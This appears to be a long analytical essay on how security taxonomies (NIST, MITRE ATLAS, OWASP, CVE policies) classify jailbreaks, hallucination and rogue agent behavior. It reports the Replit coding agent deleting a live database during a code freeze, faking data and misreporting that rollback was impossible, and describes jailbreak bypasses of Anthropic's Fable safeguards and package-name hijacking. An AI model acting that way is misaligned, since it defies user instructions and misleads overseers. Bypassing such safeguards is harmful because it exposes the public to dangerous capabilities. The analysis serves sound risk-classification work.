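NIST's framework treats the characteristics of trustworthy AI as distinct properties, so a system can have one and lack another. NIST warns against systems that are "inaccurate but secure" and others that are highly secure but unfair. The furniture shop's chatbot, for example, can resist every attack in testing and still get the refund policy wrong. But a single event can show that a system lacks several of these properties. NIST also expects the characteristics to influence each other and warns that addressing them one at a time won't make a system trustworthy. Its list is therefore best read as a checklist whose items deliberately overlap.

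Some users of these standards need firmer divisions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* maps NIST's "secure and resilient", the information security entry in AI 600-1 and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement to a single category, security and misuse. It puts unintentional failures under reliability because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". That is a good reason to give the two kinds of work to different specialists, but a weaker reason to file each incident under only one category. An auditor who files the deleted database only under reliability could miss that the password gave too much access, and one who files it only under security could miss that the agent misread the tables.

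## Jailbreaks and harmful outputs in attack taxonomies

Unlike trustworthiness standards, attack taxonomies list what attackers do to a system. Jailbreaks fit easily into such a list, and three widely used taxonomies include them. There is less agreement on whether the weakness they exploit is a security flaw of the kind that software companies register and patch.

In the jailbreak case, a bypassed refusal leads to a harmful output, but either can happen without the other. The shoe-shop customer with the school essay bypasses a rule but harms nobody. If someone asks a chatbot for a strong bathroom cleaner and it recommends a mixture that gives off the same poisonous gas, the gas could kill the user even though nobody has bypassed anything.

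### Misuse in NIST's taxonomy

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goal. For generative models, the goals include violating availability or integrity and compromising privacy, which roughly correspond to the three traditional security properties. A fourth goal is misuse, which Vassilev defines in slides on the taxonomy as deliberately circumventing technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use.

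The jailbreak case meets this definition. It would not count as an integrity violation, which Vassilev's slides define as causing incorrect output, because the directions for the gas are correct. Because NIST treats misuse as a separate goal, it doesn't need OWASP's argument that manipulating a model counts as modifying it. The forwarded-mail case is an indirect prompt injection, which the taxonomy's index lists under availability, integrity and privacy, but not under misuse.

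Misuse is defined by whether someone circumvents the owner's restrictions, not by whether the output is harmful. Getting the shoe shop's chatbot to write a school essay therefore counts as misuse if the shop had restricted the chatbot by technical means. But if the chatbot in the jailbreak case had given the same deadly directions when first asked, without the story about a novel, the user would not have circumvented a restriction, and the exchange would not count as misuse.

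The bathroom cleaner example is also outside the taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can cause failures such as inaccuracy without an adversary, but leave these out because the research literature on attacks doesn't cover them. That reason concerns only the scope of the research, so it leaves open who should deal with these failures. The index lists "misaligned outputs" under integrity, but the taxonomy covers only attacks, so the entry presumably excludes a model that goes wrong without an attacker.

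### Jailbreaks and external harm in MITRE ATLAS

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *LLM Jailbreak* defines a jailbreak as an adversary getting a language model to ignore or override its safety behavior or its guardrails (the rules and filters around it) to obtain output the model is meant to withhold. The definition also covers changing the model itself, so someone who downloads a free model and removes its refusals on their own computer has jailbroken it, even though they have not entered anyone else's system.

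MITRE connects jailbreaking to two aims of ordinary hacking. One is defense evasion, or getting past protections, which lets the adversary make the model reveal information or generate harmful content. The other is privilege escalation, or gaining unauthorized powers, for example by making an agent use its tools for the adversary's purposes. Jailbreaking a chatbot that has no tools involves only defense evasion, because the chatbot can only produce text.

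ATLAS has a separate category, External Harms, for damage outside the attacked system. The category covers more than injuries to the public. In an older copy of ATLAS kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, it includes the theft of a model as intellectual property. Injuries from the gas would presumably belong there too. Because the bypass and the harm have separate entries, an analyst can record a jailbreak that hurt nobody, but would still have no technique to record for the bathroom cleaner, because that case involved no adversary.

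### Jailbreaking as prompt injection in the OWASP list

The 2025 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection rather than a separate entry, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* The summary includes harmful content and unauthorized access among the possible results.

OWASP (2026) again ranked prompt injection first in its new edition, published in August 2026. A summary by TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, mentions both direct and indirect jailbreaks under this entry. The jailbreak case and the forwarded-mail case therefore fall under the same entry, although the user is the attacker in the first and the victim in the second.

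The ranking reflects practitioners' concerns more than how often incidents occur. According to TechFeed, their votes made up about 75% of the weighting, and data from 7,714 incidents made up the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection came first despite fairly few recorded incidents.

The shared heading is a problem for a company looking for a remedy. TechFeed reports that the project's leaders, Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, advise companies to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and to limit the damage a fooled model can do. This works well for the forwarded mail, since the company could require the woman's approval before the assistant sends anything. It helps much less with the jailbreak, because the answer itself is harmful and the company can do little except filter it before the user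 sees it.

The bathroom cleaner example fits poorly under prompt injection because the user did nothing to change how the chatbot behaved. OWASP's misinformation entry would suit it better, since the chatbot presented a dangerous mixture as a cleaning product.

### The CVE program and guardrail bypasses

A catalog of attacks can include jailbreaking without settling whether a model susceptible to it has a vulnerability. Such catalogs also list phishing, though no one registers an employee's susceptibility to phishing as a software flaw.

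The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, the main register of software flaws, gives each disclosed vulnerability a standard ID. Its position on AI was still in draft in October 2025, when the CVE Board (2025) discussed a playbook on which flaws in AI products should get IDs. The working group that drafted the playbook emphasized that most issues arise in the applications that use models, not in the models. The Board's minutes mention prompt injection but not jailbreaks, and they record a need for more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses or exploits.

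The organizations that assign CVE IDs, many of them software companies, largely decide which flaws receive one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each organization describes which vulnerabilities it covers. OpenAI (2025) covers technical flaws in its products that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities" that concern behavior or content, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. People can report these through other channels.

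OpenAI's policy gives no reason for this exclusion, and it still calls the excluded problems vulnerabilities. The lack of an ID is also weak evidence that a problem isn't a security flaw. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve IDs for faults on its own servers, where its public chatbot runs, so a jailbreak of that chatbot would probably not get one even if the company accepted it as a security flaw.

Prompt injection can receive an ID when it exposes somebody's data. A record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a restricted entry about a bug or task. A record from August 2026 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a way to bypass the consent check in an Amazon tool that runs code for agents. Like a chatbot's refusal, the check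 is meant to stop something from happening, but it is part of an application and controls what an agent may run, whereas a refusal controls only what a model may write.

The table applies each document to the school essay, the poisonous gas and the bathroom cleaner.

| Document | Bypass, harmless output | Bypass, harmful output | Harmful output, no bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Misuse | Misuse | Not covered |
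| MITRE ATLAS | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, with any injuries under External Harms | Not covered |
| OWASP list | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Misinformation, if the content is false |
| OpenAI's CVE policy | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

### The content-policy argument

NVIDIA has explained the narrow position more fully than OpenAI has. It argues that CVE IDs should be assigned to software frameworks and applications, not to models. For instance, if an attacker gets a model to reveal parts of its training data, NVIDIA regards the model as behaving as expected and wants the protection built into the system around it.

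The same reasoning can apply to jailbreaks. A security boundary keeps people away from data or powers they have no right to. The user in the jailbreak case didn't cross one, because he was allowed to message the chatbot and read its answers. He broke a content policy, much like someone who posts abuse on a forum, which the forum's owner wouldn't consider a security breach.

Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws in how they can be repaired. GCVE's record of a GitLab flaw from October 2026 lists the versions customers should upgrade to, but no developer can offer a version of a model that is free of jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, reports that the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A register of jailbreaks would therefore never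 be complete.

Resilient Cyber accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion. Software never runs out of flaws either, and security teams respond by scoring them and fixing the worst first. Resilient Cyber sees a jailbreak as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. The comparison is persuasive as advice on organizing the work, but it doesn't answer the objection about boundaries, because a team could score and rank content policy breaches the same way.

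The content-policy argument is weaker when the model is an agent. A user who jailbreaks a support agent with access to every customer's account may read other people's records, which is a loss of confidentiality. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that the same technique poses a very different risk against a customer-service chatbot than against a model that controls live infrastructure. If OpenAI's exclusion applied to every jailbreak regardless of what the model can access, it would conflict with the company's own criterion.

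### The access-control argument

The opposing argument applies even if the model has no tools and holds nobody's data. Access control is the part of security that determines who may use what, through means such as passwords and locked doors. If a model can do something dangerous that other available tools cannot, and only a safeguard keeps the public from using that ability, the safeguard acts as access control. Someone who gets past it gains an ability that the owner had reserved for others. NIST's general framework supports this reading, because its definition of security covers unauthorized *use* as well as access.

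The argument holds only if some people have permission to use the ability and others don't, and if the safeguard withholds something that people without permission couldn't easily get elsewhere.

Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If safeguards flag a question to Fable, a less capable model often answers instead (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

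The first fact holds because Anthropic approves some organizations and not others. The second seems to hold too. Anthropic warns that people could misuse the model to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build bioweapons. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, compared with 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. On a test of scientific research, where the safeguards apparently matter little, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. A Fable user who fully bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards would have roughly the same capabilities as an approved Mythos customer.

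In a post about the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic said that professional testers who break into a company's systems at its request do much the same things as criminals, but differ in who they are and who authorized the work. As a substitute for checking identity, Anthropic expected to block requests for help with this work on Fable 5 until it had better ways of limiting access to people known to be trustworthy.

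Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of dangerous use. Unlike a password check, which verifies identity, a classifier mainly evaluates what is being requested, so it may block a hospital's security team as well as a criminal. Anthropic checks identity separately, when an organization applies for fuller access. The two parts still depend on each other, because the application process would protect very little if anyone could get the same help from Fable.

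### The June 2026 bypass

In June 2026, a reported bypass led the US government to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a single model under two sets of rules. The controls came three days after the June 9 release and barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code that showed how to exploit one of them.

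In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

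This dispute was mostly about how much the bypass let users do. Anthropic argued that this jailbreak gave users no special abilities, when it could have replied that a jailbreak only breaks a content policy. Its defense shares the main premise of the access-control argument, that a bypass becomes serious when it gives users an ability the public doesn't otherwise have.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless programming requests more often than before. A patch for ordinary software can have side effects too, but it usually eliminates the vulnerability it was written to fix.

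### What the safeguard withholds

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find it

If the first measure is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is merely "informational".

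The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, on the assumption that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero, since every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but a strange way to decide whether a boundary exists, because the jailbreak bypasses the same restriction in both cases.

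Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Someone who bypasses the safeguard for one of these requests gets an answer the company had no particular reason to withhold. Anthropic can also change which requests it blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. A user who tricked Fable into answering a harmless biology question in July might have gotten the same answer a month later without a bypass.

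The access-control argument therefore holds for the dangerous abilities at the center of Fable's safeguards, but not for much of the margin around them. To classify a bypass, a developer has to know what it unlocked and whether anyone else was allowed to have it, because the wording of the prompt alone isn't enough.

The invented jailbreak case is therefore closer to a content policy than Fable is. Nothing suggests that the chatbot's developer lets approved customers ask about the gas, so the user has not taken a privilege reserved for someone else. If the directions are also easy to find in a library, the refusal withholds little. But if the developer sold the same model without the refusal to vetted chemists, and the directions were hard to find, the same dozen messages would defeat an access control.

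## Hallucination as a security risk

A model can hallucinate an answer to an honest question, whereas a jailbreak involves a user who is working against the developer. Two OWASP projects disagree about whether hallucination is a security matter. The AI Exchange, a reference work on AI security, excludes harm from hallucination. The GenAI Security Project includes it, as "misinformation", in its list of ten main risks. The entry rose from ninth place to seventh in the edition dated August 3, 2026.

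### The AI Exchange's four responsibilities

OWASP's AI Exchange divides trustworthy AI into four responsibilities. Responsible use means applying AI only in lawful and ethical ways, for example by having people review a model's choice of job applicants. Performance is how well the model's outputs serve their purpose. Impartiality means that the model doesn't mistreat particular groups. Security means protecting the system against attacks. Performance and impartiality both concern "standard" correctness, which the Exchange defines as correctness "when not under attack". The Exchange assigns standard correctness to data and model engineers and gives hallucination as a well-known example of incorrect output.

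This is the adversary test, and under it the same false sentence can fall to different teams depending on whether an attacker caused it. A refund policy that the furniture shop's chatbot invents is a performance problem for the engineers, but it becomes a security problem if a rival planted it in a document that the chatbot consults. The Exchange splits robustness in the same way, because malicious variations in input often need different countermeasures from natural ones.

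The Exchange also covers only threats against AI systems, not harm they cause. It acknowledges that language models may write code with security holes, help attackers create malware or cause harm through hallucinations, but puts all of this outside its scope. This limit excludes more than the adversary test does. The invented-package case eventually involves a criminal, but he attacks programmers through a public registry and does not attack the assistant, so the Exchange would leave the case out even after the thefts begin.

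The Exchange's firm limits suit a document that feeds into formal standards. Its contributors supplied 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to the European draft prEN 18282. This may help explain why ISO/IEC 27090 contains so little on accidental failures.

The Exchange's advice on defenses still covers hallucination, warning that it can cause an agent to take unwanted actions, as prompt injection can. The Exchange connects the risk of underestimating a model's errors to every security control, and most strongly to "least model privilege", giving a model only the permissions it needs. A company that follows this advice will limit the damage a hallucinating model can do, even if it never records hallucination as a security risk.

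### From overreliance to misinformation

The GenAI Security Project's list has had an entry of this kind since 2023, when it was called "overreliance" and ranked ninth. The next edition, the 2025 list, came out in November 2024 and kept the entry in ninth place. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing software for AI agents, that edition renamed the entry "misinformation" and moved its focus from the user's behavior to the model's output.

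OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* treats hallucination as a major cause of misinformation, alongside biased training data and incomplete information. It still lists overreliance as a related problem that makes the damage worse. Its examples include court cases that ChatGPT made up, chatbots that presented unsupported medical treatments as still under debate, and coding assistants that recommend insecure or nonexistent packages.

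The entry calls misinformation a "core vulnerability" that can lead to security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability. Only the first is clearly about security. In one of its scenarios, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough. The chatbot's poor information harms patients, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP describes this as a "safety and security breakdown" that needed no attacker, but it doesn't identify anything that was insecure. The broadest definitions in NIST's glossary would allow the word "vulnerability" here, since they cover weaknesses that nobody exploits, but they would also cover almost any defect in any product.

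The 2026 edition makes a better case. It defines misinformation, according to Infosecurity Magazine, as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Including workflows and agents matters because programs usually proceed without the checks a person could make on a doubtful answer.

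Respan also explains how the 2026 list separates misinformation from improper output handling, which is in tenth place. Misinformation is output that is wrong, while improper output handling is the unsafe use of a model's output, as when a website runs harmful code from an answer. The list now puts insecure code written by coding assistants under improper output handling. A recommendation for a package that doesn't exist is a false statement, so it presumably still counts as misinformation.

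### The weight of the incident data

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment alone. For the 2026 edition, the project also built classifiers to read 7,714 incident records and found that 6,639 of them, or about 86%, had enough detail to sort, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project's leaders gave this data only a quarter of the weight so that a single noisy year wouldn't override practitioners' collective judgment, but a wide gap between the data and the vote could still move an entry.

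The gap was widest for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, which sells application security tools.

The table uses invented ranks to show how incident data, with a quarter of the weight, can move an entry. Each combined score is 0.75 times the vote rank plus 0.25 times the incident-data rank, and a lower score is better.

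| Entry | Vote rank | Incident rank | Combined score | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 7 |
| Entry A | 7 | 9 | 7.50 | 8 |
| Entry B | 8 | 7 | 7.75 | 9 |
| Entry C | 10 | 6 | 9.00 | 10 |

With these weights, three places in the incident ranking count as much as one place in the vote. Misinformation ends up above two entries that voters ranked higher. It can't rank above the top six entries in the vote, because even an entry that came sixth in the vote and tenth in the incident ranking would score 7.00.

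OWASP probably didn't average ranks in exactly this way. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone, so it ranked eleventh at best in the incident data. Even if it came first in the vote, this formula would give it at least 0.75 + 2.75 = 3.50. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the data agreed, would score 2.00 if it came second in both and would take first place, but prompt injection kept that position. A formula that used scores instead of ranks could produce that result if prompt injection won the vote by a large enough margin.

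### An AI-harm database among the sources

Invicti mentions only public vulnerability databases as the source of the incidents. ReversingLabs and Respan say the project also used a database of harm caused by AI, which could account for much of the result.

Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products. OpenAI, for instance, does not assign CVE IDs to hallucinations. A made-up court case is unlikely to appear in such a database, but there is no reason to leave it out of a database of AI harm. Most of the misinformation incidents therefore probably came from the harm database, and the entry's rank would depend on how many records each source supplied.

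Suppose, again with invented figures, that misinformation makes up 1% of the records in the vulnerability databases and 50% of those in the harm database. If the project takes 5,000 records from the first source and 1,000 from the second, it finds 550 cases of misinformation, or about 9%. If it takes 3,000 from each, it finds 1,530, or about 26%. The share rises because more of the records come from the harm database, not because the models are less accurate.

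The choice of databases also partly decides in advance whether misinformation counts as a security risk. If the project had counted only attacks as security incidents, it would have had little use for a harm database, and misinformation would probably have ranked much lower. The data can show that false output is common among recorded AI failures, but not that it is a security failure.

The vote can be doubted for a similar reason. Invicti thinks security teams rank misinformation low because they haven't caught up with how dangerous a wrong answer can be when it goes straight into other software. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from Mend.io, another security vendor, argues that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, but that the most expensive failures in the incident record don't involve one. The incident ranking doesn't support the claim about expense, because it reflects how often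 incidents occurred, not what they cost.

Another, simpler explanation for the low vote is that security engineers may know that models make things up every day but still rank misinformation near the bottom because they consider accuracy someone else's job. Their votes would then reflect what they think belongs to security rather than how common the problem is. The votes wouldn't contradict the incident data, but a weighted average of the two would be hard to interpret.

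Prompt injection shows the opposite gap, since it is rated a high risk but few successful attacks appear in public databases. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to prevent such attacks. That is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would also be low if the risk were overrated.

### Wrong answers that become wrong actions

The ways an error can lead to a security loss are a stronger argument for the entry than the incident counts. One way, which needs no attacker, is for a person or program to act on a model's wrong answer.

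Invicti imagines a coding assistant that checks a company's software and reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist. An engineer spends three hours investigating it, but the company's systems and data are as safe as before. For a clearer example of a security failure, suppose a company lets a model review requests for access to customer records. A contractor whose job ended last month is still on an automatic renewal list. The model wrongly reports that the contract is still running, and the access system lets the contractor keep the account. Someone without authority can now read confidential records, which is a security failure under the violation test even though nobody has attacked anything and the contractor may not notice.

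According to Respan, a model's error becomes dangerous when something downstream trusts it. The company could therefore fix this fault without a better model, by having the access system look up the end date in the contracts database. The 2026 list similarly recommends grounding outputs in authoritative sources and verifying claims before acting on them. OWASP's announcement of the list (2026) extends the advice about fooled models to models that fail on their own. The lookup would work equally well if an outsider had tricked the model into approving the contractor.

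The list has a separate entry, excessive agency, for the permissions that make such errors harmful. The access example belongs under both entries because the model's output was false and the company gave the model too much authority.

### Invented package names

The other mechanism does need an attacker, who exploits an error that the model makes on its own. In the invented-package case, the criminal happens to notice a false name. OWASP's 2025 entry describes a more systematic method. Attackers test popular coding assistants to find nonexistent package names that the assistants often recommend. They then publish malicious packages under those names in widely used registries. Programmers who trust the recommendation install the packages, which can give the attackers unauthorized access or a backdoor.

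This attack depends less on how often an assistant makes mistakes than on how often it repeats the same one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant recommends a million packages a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, don't exist. If every false name is different, a criminal who registers one will reach almost nobody. If a single name accounts for 500 of the recommendations, registering it exposes up to 500 programmers a day to the malicious package.

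Two assistants with the same error rate can therefore expose their users to very different risks. Measuring accuracy alone won't reveal the difference, so a developer has to ask the same questions many times, in different wordings, and count how often each false name appears. This is a security test even though the questions are innocent, because an attacker would run the same test to choose a name.

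The assistant could look up each package in the registry before recommending it, but this works only until the criminal registers the name, because the lookup then succeeds. Alice's checksum had the same weakness, since it detected noise on the line but not a forgery by Eve. The assistant needs a check that an attacker can't pass just by uploading a package. For example, it could check each package against a list that the company has already reviewed. OWASP's advice to cross-check outputs and validate them automatically will stop the attack only if the check covers whether the package is trustworthy as well as whether it exists.

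Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, distinguishes AI systems that misbehave under non-adversarial conditions from attackers who construct inputs to get results they control. The package attack falls between the two because the programmer writes the input and the assistant makes an ordinary mistake. The criminal controls only the package the programmer finds when following the assistant's advice.

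The Exchange's limits make little sense for the assistant's developer, who gains nothing by waiting until a criminal exploits a hallucination to address the problem. They make more sense for the programmer's employer, which has to defend itself against malicious packages whether a chatbot, a colleague or a web forum recommended them.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian case involved misinformation without either mechanism. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already traveled. It also linked to a page on the airline's website stating that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought his tickets, traveled and applied for the refund, which Air Canada refused.

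British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks* explains. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed him a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- he reasonably relied on the statement
- he suffered a loss as a result

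None of these requires an attacker, unauthorized access or an altered record. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and rejected it, along with the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against the rest of the website.

OWASP uses this case as its first example of misinformation, but the usual security controls would not have prevented the error. The chatbot needed no special permissions to give the wrong answer, since it was built to answer customers. A filter for suspicious input would not have flagged Moffatt's question. The airline needed a chatbot that checked the correct policy before replying, and building that is work for the people responsible for accuracy.

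The tribunal found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable, whereas the entry's old name, "Overreliance", suggests that the user trusted it too much. OWASP still recommends encouraging users to verify a model's output. This may prevent some losses, but a company can't count on it to shift responsibility to its customers. Pinsent Masons cautions that the judgment applies only to this case, though it expects courts to hold companies responsible at first for the AI tools they offer to consumers.

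### How much of this belongs to security

The main objection to the misinformation entry is that the term "security" stops being useful if it covers every error. A shop assistant who misremembers the refund policy has not breached the shop's security, and it is hard to see why the same mistake by a chatbot would be a breach. A security team responsible for every false answer would also have to judge medical advice, legal citations and terms of sale. It would probably do this badly, and it would have less time to defend against attackers.

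The misinformation entry is useful for raising awareness, which is the purpose the AI Exchange recommends the list for. An application developer benefits from seeing misinformation there, whichever team will handle it. But Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers also treat OWASP's material as a baseline, and that companies build security questionnaires around the numbered entries. A question about misinformation on such a questionnaire will probably go to the security team, whether or not that team can do anything about it.

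Another defense is that the same controls often limit both errors and attacks. This is true of permissions, but it doesn't settle whether errors are a security risk. A sprinkler limits fires from both arson and faulty wiring, though only arson is an attack. The AI Exchange recommends limiting a model's privileges because the model may make a mistake or be misled, but it leaves the mistakes themselves to the engineers.

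A narrower rule would keep the useful part of the entry by counting a hallucination as a security problem only if acting on it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, or if an outsider can predict the error and use it against someone. The contractor's access meets the first condition. The invented package meets the second once the assistant starts repeating the name. Moffatt's case and the medical chatbot meet neither, although the chatbot's errors could do far more harm than many security breaches. The chatbot would be a serious safety problem, and the company would need doctors more than security staff to test it.

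Under the second condition, the invented refund can become a security problem. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot promises the same ninety-day refund whenever someone phrases the question in a certain way. People could share the wording online, buy sofas, use them for two months and demand their money back. They would be exploiting a predictable error, even though the chatbot would be making the same mistake it made with the first honest customer. Under the test in Moffatt's case, these customers should lose because they can't reasonably rely on a promise they know to be false. But the shop couldn't tell them from honest buyers by their chat logs.

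## Harmful agent behavior without an attacker

A chatbot's hallucination does harm only when a person or program acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistakes. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, although nobody had attacked the agent. That December, OWASP published a separate list of the ten main risks for agents, and its leaders used the deletion as an example. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project already covered excessive agency but needed to go deeper, and that they designed the new entries in response to incidents.

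### The Replit deletion

Replit lets people create software by describing it in plain language. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, blogged about trying it on July 12, 2025, and was delighted at first. Most of what is known about the following week comes from his own posts, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) retells:

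1. Lemkin told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), it also had orders to show all proposed changes before making them.
2. On July 18, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.
3. The agent deleted the live database during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze", a phrase that Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes.
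4. In reply to his questions, the agent stated that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error of judgment.
5. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version. He later found that the rollback function worked.
6. On July 20, Lemkin tried to freeze the code again, and the agent broke the freeze within seconds.

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The loss was temporary, although the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls it permanent.

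There is less evidence that the agent tried to conceal what it had done. Its statement about the rollback was false, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's documentation said a rollback would undo database changes. But a model can get this wrong just as it can get a refund policy wrong. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), Lemkin thought the agent might have made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. The word "panicked" is also weak evidence, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

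Replit responded by automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, which would have prevented the deletion whatever caused it. It also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change live code.

### Whether a rogue agent has to be compromised

Most of the ten entries in OWASP's agentic list describe attacks, such as hidden prompts, poisoned tools and forged messages between agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues instead associate the last entry, ASI10 ("Rogue Agents"), with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and give Replit as the example.

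*Agentic Security*, a slide deck (Sotiropoulos, 2026), gives two versions of the definition. One, on a slide marked "Release Candidate", covers "compromised or malicious agents" that deviate from their intended goals. The other covers an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised". Security companies' summaries differ in the same way. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* uses "compromised or malicious", while Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* includes misaligned agents.

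Trend Micro's older *Rogue AI Part 1* divides rogue AI into malicious systems that attackers install for their own purposes, subverted systems, and accidental systems that result from human error or the limits of the technology. The phrase "compromised or malicious" leaves out accidental systems, such as Replit's agent.

Two other summaries define the entry by what the agent does, whatever started it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* says that ASI10 concerns the loss of "behavioral integrity" once an agent has begun to diverge. It says that an outside attack can start the divergence, but doesn't say that one is required. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson for programmers, makes the same point but defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised", which doesn't fit its own real-world comparison. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital left old code running on one server after a faulty software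 update, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had attacked the firm, and every trade was authorized.

The entry is best read as covering uncompromised agents too, because requiring a compromised agent would exclude the example its leaders chose. But a company that copies only the shorter definition into its risk register may leave out accidents.

"Misaligned" doesn't fit the Replit incident perfectly either. According to Sotiropoulos's slides, the agent hallucinated a maintenance task and then ran the command that deleted the data. If so, it made a factual mistake, which is weak evidence of misalignment. The behavior sounds more sinister in the slides' quotation that the agent "hid it and lied about it", which they attribute to Replit's chief executive but other accounts attribute to Lemkin.

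The deleted-database case has the same difficulty. For ASI02, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", Sotiropoulos describes an attacker whose input leads an agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent in the database case makes nearly the same mistake without an attacker, so the case belongs under ASI10, if it belongs anywhere on the list. Like the adversary test, choosing between the two entries therefore requires knowing the cause.

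Google's Secure AI Framework, the company's guide to protecting AI systems, lists a risk called "rogue actions" that explicitly covers an agent's accidental actions as well as malicious ones, so it would include the Replit incident. Google's bug bounty uses the same phrase for something else.

### Errors that spread between agents

ASI08, "Cascading Failures", includes accidents. Its definition in the release candidate covers "a single fault or malicious event" that spreads through connected agents and does more damage as it goes. Henderson and Nagpal's draft of the entry in *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* lists hallucination as a possible cause, alongside malicious input, a corrupted tool and compromised memory.

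Sotiropoulos gives the example of a company that uses several agents to defend its network. One agent mistakes ordinary traffic for a coordinated attack, either because it hallucinated or because somebody planted a false alert. The other agents accept the warning and automatically isolate parts of the network and shut down services, causing an outage.

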